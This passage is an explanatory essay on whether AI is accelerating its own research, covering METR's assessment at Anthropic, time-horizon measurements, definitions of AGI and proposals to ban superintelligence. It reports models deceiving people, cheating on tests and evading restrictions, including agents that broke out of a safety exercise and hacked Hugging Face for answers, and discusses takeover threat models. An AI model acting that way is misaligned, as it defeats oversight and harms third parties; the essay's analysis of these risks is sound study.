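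That condition follows from the equation. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers has grown, the extra researchers must have just offset the increasing difficulty of the work. If software doubled twice for every doubling of the workforce, λ must be twice β, so k is positive. If the workforce had to double twice for one doubling of the software, k is negative.

Forethought found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. For language models, it used an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of given ability had fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months, though this was partly due to cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought chose a figure between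 the two and assumed that efficiency doubled every six months. It measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and concluded that the first fully automated AI researchers might produce dramatically better AI within months.

Six months is a compromise between two figures that measure different things. Forethought reports very different doubling times for other fields, about 15 months for image recognition and 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota. In one analysis, close to half of algorithm families had seen almost no improvement in several decades when applied to very large problems. AI software could also improve this little once researchers have found the easy gains.

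The calculation also credits researchers with some progress that must have come from chips, because laboratories were buying far more chips for experiments while the number of researchers was growing. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips doesn't increase. The historical ratio therefore probably overstates what extra researchers could achieve alone, and it doesn't settle the sign of k.

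### Chips for experiments and time for training

Critics of the runaway argument say that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and that each test uses chips. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for chips. In the equation, this lowers λ, because extra researchers add less when they share the same equipment. If β were 0.4, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower k from 0.2 to −0.1, and progress would slow down instead of running away.

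Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them each year. It adds that training runs could become progressively shorter for the same reason, and that automated researchers might choose their experiments more carefully than people do. These replies are reasonable as long as small experiments are informative. But some methods work on a small model and fail on a large one, and a laboratory has to test at close to full size to find out which. Those tests won't need less computing power if the laboratory keeps using its efficiency gains to train larger models.

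### The tasks left to people

The speed-up is also limited if AI can do most of the research but not all of it. Under Amdahl's law, a formula used in computer engineering, if a share h of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. Suppose people must still do 20 per cent of the work at their old pace. If AI does the other 80 per cent ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about 4.8 times faster. The total gain can never be more than fivefold, because the part left to people takes a fifth of the original time by itself.

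If people still did 5 per cent of the work of AI research, automation could speed it up at most twentyfold. At 1 per cent the maximum would be a hundredfold, and at zero there would be no maximum. Automating the last few per cent could therefore matter more than automating the first half, which at best doubles the speed.

This calculation depends on the share of AI research that AI can do and the returns to doing more of it, measured by k. It doesn't require human-level ability, just as Good's loop needs only a machine that is good at designing machines. A model that beat nearly everyone at nearly everything, but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running, would leave the ceiling in place. If k is negative, even complete automation brings only a burst of progress that fades.

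There are two replies to the objection. First, a large acceleration can come well before full automation, a point METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking. Second, people's share of the work isn't fixed. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code, and it now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change as well. A company can always speed up such a step by handing more of it to AI, but it then gives up one of its checks on what the AI is building.

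### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public account of how much AI already contributes to building AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

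Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless tried to work out what it implies. If a researcher spent half the time on code before AI and half on everything else, and every result needed both in fixed proportion, then a researcher whose code took no time would get twice as many results, with twice as much code. Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise doesn't fit such a strict bottleneck. He calculates that if the new lines are as good as the old ones, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and a reader commented on the note that easier coding had let his team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

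Anthropic also tests its models on a standard exercise, in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

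Another experiment covered more of the research process. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The researchers scored each solution by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

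Choosing problems matters most for how far AI-driven progress could go, and there is little evidence on how well models do it. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, acted as judge and compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the selection favoured the models, because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are improving at this kind of judgement, but the test gives no reason to think they have caught up with good researchers.

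### Why it is hard to measure the speed-up

In March 2026, the median answer from 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The essay considers this very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

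In a wider survey by METR (2026), the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents said AI had made them about three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which developers had overestimated how much AI helped them.

Controlled trials should be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. Developers list their tasks, and researchers randomly choose the ones for which AI is allowed. METR (2026) found that developers were keeping some tasks off the list. One admitted to leaving out work that AI could finish in two hours, for fear of having to spend 20 hours doing it by hand. AI helps most with those tasks, so a trial without them would understate AI's effect.

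Early estimates of the speed-up were modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

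### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by measuring how fast the models were improving rather than how productive people felt. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR access to information including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of efficiency improvements, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. It takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

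The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used this and the other evidence to estimate that the overall pace of progress had doubled. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the baseline pace.

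Anthropic's document for its model Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who see only public models can therefore fall far behind. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with non-public data and found that the report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

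METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considered this estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and not yet making important contributions by itself.

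In informal polls in October, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 per cent of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast.

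METR named several ways it could be wrong. The index favours tasks that a computer can check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. But METR also mentioned signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and said that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's text in German.

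The most serious weakness is that hardly anyone can check the work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the report harder to check. The Indian Express quotes him defending them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

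That is a fair reason, given the report's subject, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust it, since METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and they went against its expectations. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

### One doubling of speed

AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and the effect is now large enough to show in the rate at which its models improve. This doesn't by itself show that a runaway has begun, because in a runaway the rate of improvement has to keep rising. In the example with k at 0.2, the growth rate doubles after 3.6 years, again 1.8 years later and again 0.9 years after that, while METR has observed only one such doubling.

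A single doubling could also be a one-off gain from giving AI the parts of the work it does well. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes rose from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent in little over a year, so it can't rise that much again. If the remaining tasks are hard to automate, progress could settle at about twice its old pace.

Changes in training could also explain part of the acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures in public data, at about the time companies introduced models that reason at length before they answer. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work, although it had too little early data on the test to be sure. A better training method would explain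 this pattern at least as well as a feedback loop would.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training or for experiments, would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. The case for expecting more rests on this finding, which also counts against the objection about chips, at least for now. But METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic then cut the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

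Some commentators, such as thezvi, go further and say that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. thezvi also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. These forecasts depend on AI taking over the last tasks as readily as it did the first, and the results on research judgement don't yet support that. A second, faster doubling of the pace would be much stronger evidence of runaway progress. Anyone checking for one would need the same access to unreleased models that METR had.

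## Is there a point at which AI reaches human level?

The models of 2026 don't fit on the single scale of intelligence that Chalmers's argument implies when it starts from a machine at least as intelligent as a human. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

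METR found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgement. People scored philosophical arguments better than models did, according to Newsroom America. The test-design exercise produced nothing METR's staff could use, but METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A year ago, every model was clearly below that bar.

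| Ability | Leading models compared with people | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Above nearly everyone | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | thezvi |
| Self-contained software tasks | Near | About half succeed on tasks that take a person a week | Faisal |
| Designing tests of AI | Below, but improving | One model borderline, no design useful | Faisal |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Below | People did better | Newsroom America |
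| Everyday work at a research group | Below | None of six models met the employee standard | Hong |

### Why ability is so uneven

Training explains much of the pattern, since reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked, and mathematics is unusually well suited to that. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

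Employees also know things that aren't in any task description, such as why a colleague gave up on an earlier attempt. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book about AI and jobs, compares a current model to a consultant a firm can hire only once. Each consultant can read what the previous ones left behind, but does limited work before a new one takes over. An employee of average ability who stays for years may be more useful in an ordinary job than a model that is far better at mathematics.

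How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for machines. Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make one see and move like a one-year-old. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people manage them without effort and underestimate their difficulty.

AI ability is uneven even within a single job, so whether agents work at the level of a human researcher depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them and 25 per cent when writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69 per cent for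 communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

### Ways to define the point

A single answer depends on how the abilities are combined. Suppose there were ten, all equally valuable, and AI overtook people at one each year from 2020 to 2029. The same progress would reach human level in 2029 if that means matching people at every intellectual task, as in DeepMind's definition, but in 2025 if it means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter.

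Others define human level by whether AI can do whole jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* takes AGI to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, a narrower version that leaves out jobs that need a body. Obsolete considers the term AGI worn out and proposes a different standard, a machine that could join a team indefinitely and do a job from end to end. This is demanding, because the last 0.1 per cent of a job can be the part that keeps a person employed. It's also easier to observe than "intelligence", since employers would notice a machine that met the standard, but only after it existed, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent it.

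Task length is one way to measure progress before that happens. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested asking how long a task can be for an AI to still outperform most experts at most tasks of that length. An AI might beat them at tasks that take a minute, for example, but not at tasks that take a month. METR built its best-known measurement on a related idea.

### How METR measures a time horizon

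Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. The shortest took a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files was a shell script (a file of commands). Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. One eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

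To find out how long each task takes a person, the researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. These people had about five years of experience on average. The times measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

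chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent whatever the value of β. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, h was 59 minutes and β works out at about 1. The curve gives that model an 80 per cent chance of success on a 15-minute task, 20 per cent on a four-hour task and 11 per cent on an eight-hour task.

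The researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249).

News reports often give a four-month doubling time for this original chart, but that figure is closer to a later estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, and its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed.

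### The latest figure and its limits

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. METR acknowledges that most of the human completion times in the new task collection are estimates, and that it has too few tasks requiring judgement to predict how fast models will improve at them.

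METR was already often estimating human times for long tasks. In the January version, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying experts for days of work is expensive, and the problem grows as the time horizon lengthens.

The method also needs tasks that the model fails, because these show where its ability ends. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Statistical details also matter more when models pass nearly every task. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

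Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only an hour and a half at 80 per cent. METR also reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than completing each one half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

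Critics object most to the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and the sample of people small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. This is better evidence for the trend than for any particular horizon, and it is only weak evidence about tasks as messy as writing a research paper.

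In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on real work to estimate the length of task at which their models succeed 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

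Part of that gap comes from how well the people being timed know the code. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are based on the times of newcomers like these contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for this difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A fixed difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain the slower growth. Researchers may have given the models harder work as the models improved, or progress on messy work may be slower.

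### Has AGI arrived?

Public statements about AGI conflict less than they seem to. In spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had been achieved, while OpenAI's Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*. Huang meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Brockman meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, which he expected within a couple of years. Because their definitions differ, the two men could agree about today's models and still give different answers.

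Brockman's percentage also has no defined scale. It could mean the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of the research that is finished or his confidence, and each would imply a different amount of remaining work. Altman's remark in June 2025 that the event horizon was already past concerns a different question, whether it is too late to turn back, and someone could believe that it is while denying that any machine yet matched a person.

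Brockman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both say that current models are brilliant at some things and fail at simple ones. Brockman expects the failures to disappear as models improve, whereas Marcus thinks they come from the way language models work, especially when a task falls outside the material they were trained on. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, likewise argues that a system can't reach human-level intelligence by learning to predict text, because text teaches it too little about the physical world. The next few years will test these predictions about what current methods can achieve.

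So far the evidence is mixed. In a talk in October 2025, Marcus said the gains from larger models and more data had begun to fade. Since then METR's horizon has gone from a few hours to about a week, so progress on checkable work hasn't faded. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributed much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. This distinction matters for the theory of intelligence but not for a stopping rule, which has to deal with whatever the whole system can do. His complaint about reliability has held up better, as the results at Epoch and OpenAI show.

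In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender dismissed talk of approaching superintelligence as hype. They argued that the summer's hacking incidents reflected poor security and that AI's mathematical results were less original than they looked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made the second point outdated. They also objected that phrases like "runaway model" shift blame from companies to products, an objection that doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

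Some forecasters avoid the term AGI and name a more specific milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives AI somewhat less than an even chance of fully automating AI research in 2027 and contrasts this with the higher estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because both forecasts are about the same event, the outcome will show which was closer.

### When would the rule have applied?

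Suppose a law had required companies to stop once AI could do a person's full day of work, defined as an eight-hour task. On METR's tasks, with a 50 per cent success rate, the best estimate is that Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours in February 2026, though the uncertainty range extended down to five. With an 80 per cent success rate, Naam estimates that Claude Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks in early 2026. If that length kept doubling at METR's latest rate, a model would have reached eight hours that summer. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length at 80 per cent success was still only 16 minutes in October, about five doublings short of eight hours.

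Other choices of test would spread the dates further. Second Thoughts notes that language models outscored people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most purposes. A law that used that test as its limit would have stopped AI before it could do much good or harm. Models have not yet met Epoch's standard for employees, so a limit based on that standard would not have stopped development yet.

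Waiting for AI to match people at everything is the riskiest choice, because the date then depends on AI's weakest ability. In the example of ten abilities, AI catches up with people at the last one nine years after it passes them at the first. If the early abilities include breaking into computer networks or doing AI research, AI could become dangerous long before people agree that it has reached human level. By the time they agree, it might already be superintelligent in most respects.

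## Should development stop short of superintelligence?

If people don't agree that AI has reached human level until it is superintelligent in most respects, a limit set at superintelligence could also come too late. Yet most public calls for a ban now target superintelligence. The best-known early call for a halt named a particular model instead.

### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety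 protocols. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The signatories took part of their case from OpenAI, which had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. They said that point had come, but neither they nor OpenAI explained how to recognise it. The letter's phrase "more powerful" could refer to computing power, test scores or dangerous abilities. The letter also set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when it should end, so the laboratories could have resumed training that September without having written the protocols.

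No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, and Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, in December. President Biden met one of the letter's milder requests in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, politicians have mostly used the letter as a source to quote. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a draft bill to halt the building of AI data centres (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026).

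### A ban with two conditions for lifting it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until certain conditions are met rather than for a fixed term. Scientists must broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". One of the institute's pages gives the number of signatories as about 71,000, and another gives it as 134,000. They include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

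The prohibition's supporters don't all seem to want the same thing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, who describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures and denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. But the actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence is by definition a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody could ever meet the first condition for lifting the prohibition, so it would be permanent.

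The institute also describes the forbidden system in two ways. The introduction to the Statement refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". In the earlier example of ten abilities, the ban would apply in 2029 under the first wording and in 2025 under the second.

The institute published an American poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Five per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people who had no opinion. The Statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong buy-in, or in which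 countries.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's text covers both any AI that outperforms people mentally in most domains or tasks and any AI that could make and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The ban would be permanent. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

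The first definition covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense, because a system could qualify by being slightly better than people in slightly more than half of all domains. That threshold is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. How much the definition covers also depends on whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further by including systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's models already prove theorems, write software and find security flaws better than nearly everyone, and a court might well have called that a broad range. "Most" is a higher bar, but applying it requires a list of the domains to count.

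The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include a system's capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

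Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The objection is sound if courts read the words literally. METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and current models have deceived people in tests. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. But it would ban even possessing a system with a precursor trait, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

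Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Full staffing is easy to check, but it doesn't make the next model safer.

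Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured. The bill had little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

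### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would stop much earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a ban starting at superintelligence would come too late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that engineers design the training process but don't choose the goals it produces. Training rewards good behaviour, but a model can end up pursuing something that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. Similarly, natural selection shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such accidental goals would have no reason to keep people alive, and that people couldn't stop it.

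Engineers normally find such faults by testing. But they can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people, and they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Developers can correct a weak AI that fails and try again, but nobody would be left to do this after the first failure of an AI that could overpower everyone.

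This shows only that development must stop before that point. The case for stopping well before it is that nobody knows where it is. Suppose the dangerous point lies within the next ten doublings of the length of task that AI can complete, and nobody has reason to think it is more likely to fall in one doubling than another. If developers stop after five doublings, there is a 50 per cent chance that they have already passed it. To keep the chance to 10 per cent, they have to stop after one. At METR's latest rate, ten doublings would take three years and one would take less than four months.

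If the danger began at the tenth doubling, stopping that early would mean giving up nine doublings of safe progress in medicine and science. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that loss because they think disaster is close to certain once AI passes the danger point. They want to stop now, and a draft treaty from their institute would enforce the halt by capping computing power.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could avoid the problem by judging each model separately. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that scientists can't reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

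### Learning from smaller failures

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker models deceive people, cheat on tests and get around restrictions, and researchers can provoke these faults to see whether their methods catch them. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers will face the critical attempt with methods that have just worked on a very similar system.

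This is a good reply, and it changes the calculation above, because what developers learn from each doubling could narrow the range in which the danger might lie. They could then safely stop later than someone who had to choose a stopping point today.

An accident in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI could study what had gone wrong, which is the kind of learning Christiano had in mind. But a more capable group of agents could do a great deal in the time OpenAI took to discover the breach, which was nearly two weeks according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate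 office.

Christiano's reply also depends on the steps between models being small. If AI research speeds up and developers don't train new models more often, the steps will get larger, and lessons from one model will apply less well to the next. Someone who accepts the reply therefore has a reason to limit the size of the steps, even without a fixed stopping point.

The 2025 Statement would prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it would be safe. During the prohibition, scientists would have no superintelligence to study, so they would have to base that consensus on evidence from weaker systems. If they can learn as little from such evidence as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, they could never properly reach a consensus, so the Statement depends on Christiano being at least partly right.

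### A ceiling even for AI that does what people want

In their statement for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They gave a different reason for a limit, writing that even if developers made AI perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

An aligned AI has the goals that its developers or users want it to have. In the usual safety argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares share, the danger is that AI will have the wrong goals. A reliable method of alignment would remove that reason to stop, but not Altman and Brockman's. For example, a finance minister might use an aligned AI to draft the national budget, and its budgets might be better than anyone else's. She can't follow its reasoning, and her changes have always made the result worse. Although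 the AI has always followed her instructions, she now signs whatever it drafts and no longer decides anything herself.

Competition may push people to give up control even when every AI does what its owner wants. A company that lets its AI decide everything may beat one whose managers insist on understanding each decision, which gives those managers a reason to give way. A perfectly aligned AI might share the minister's wish to stay in charge, and so explain itself or hold back, but this is more plausible when one AI serves one person who values control than when people compete.

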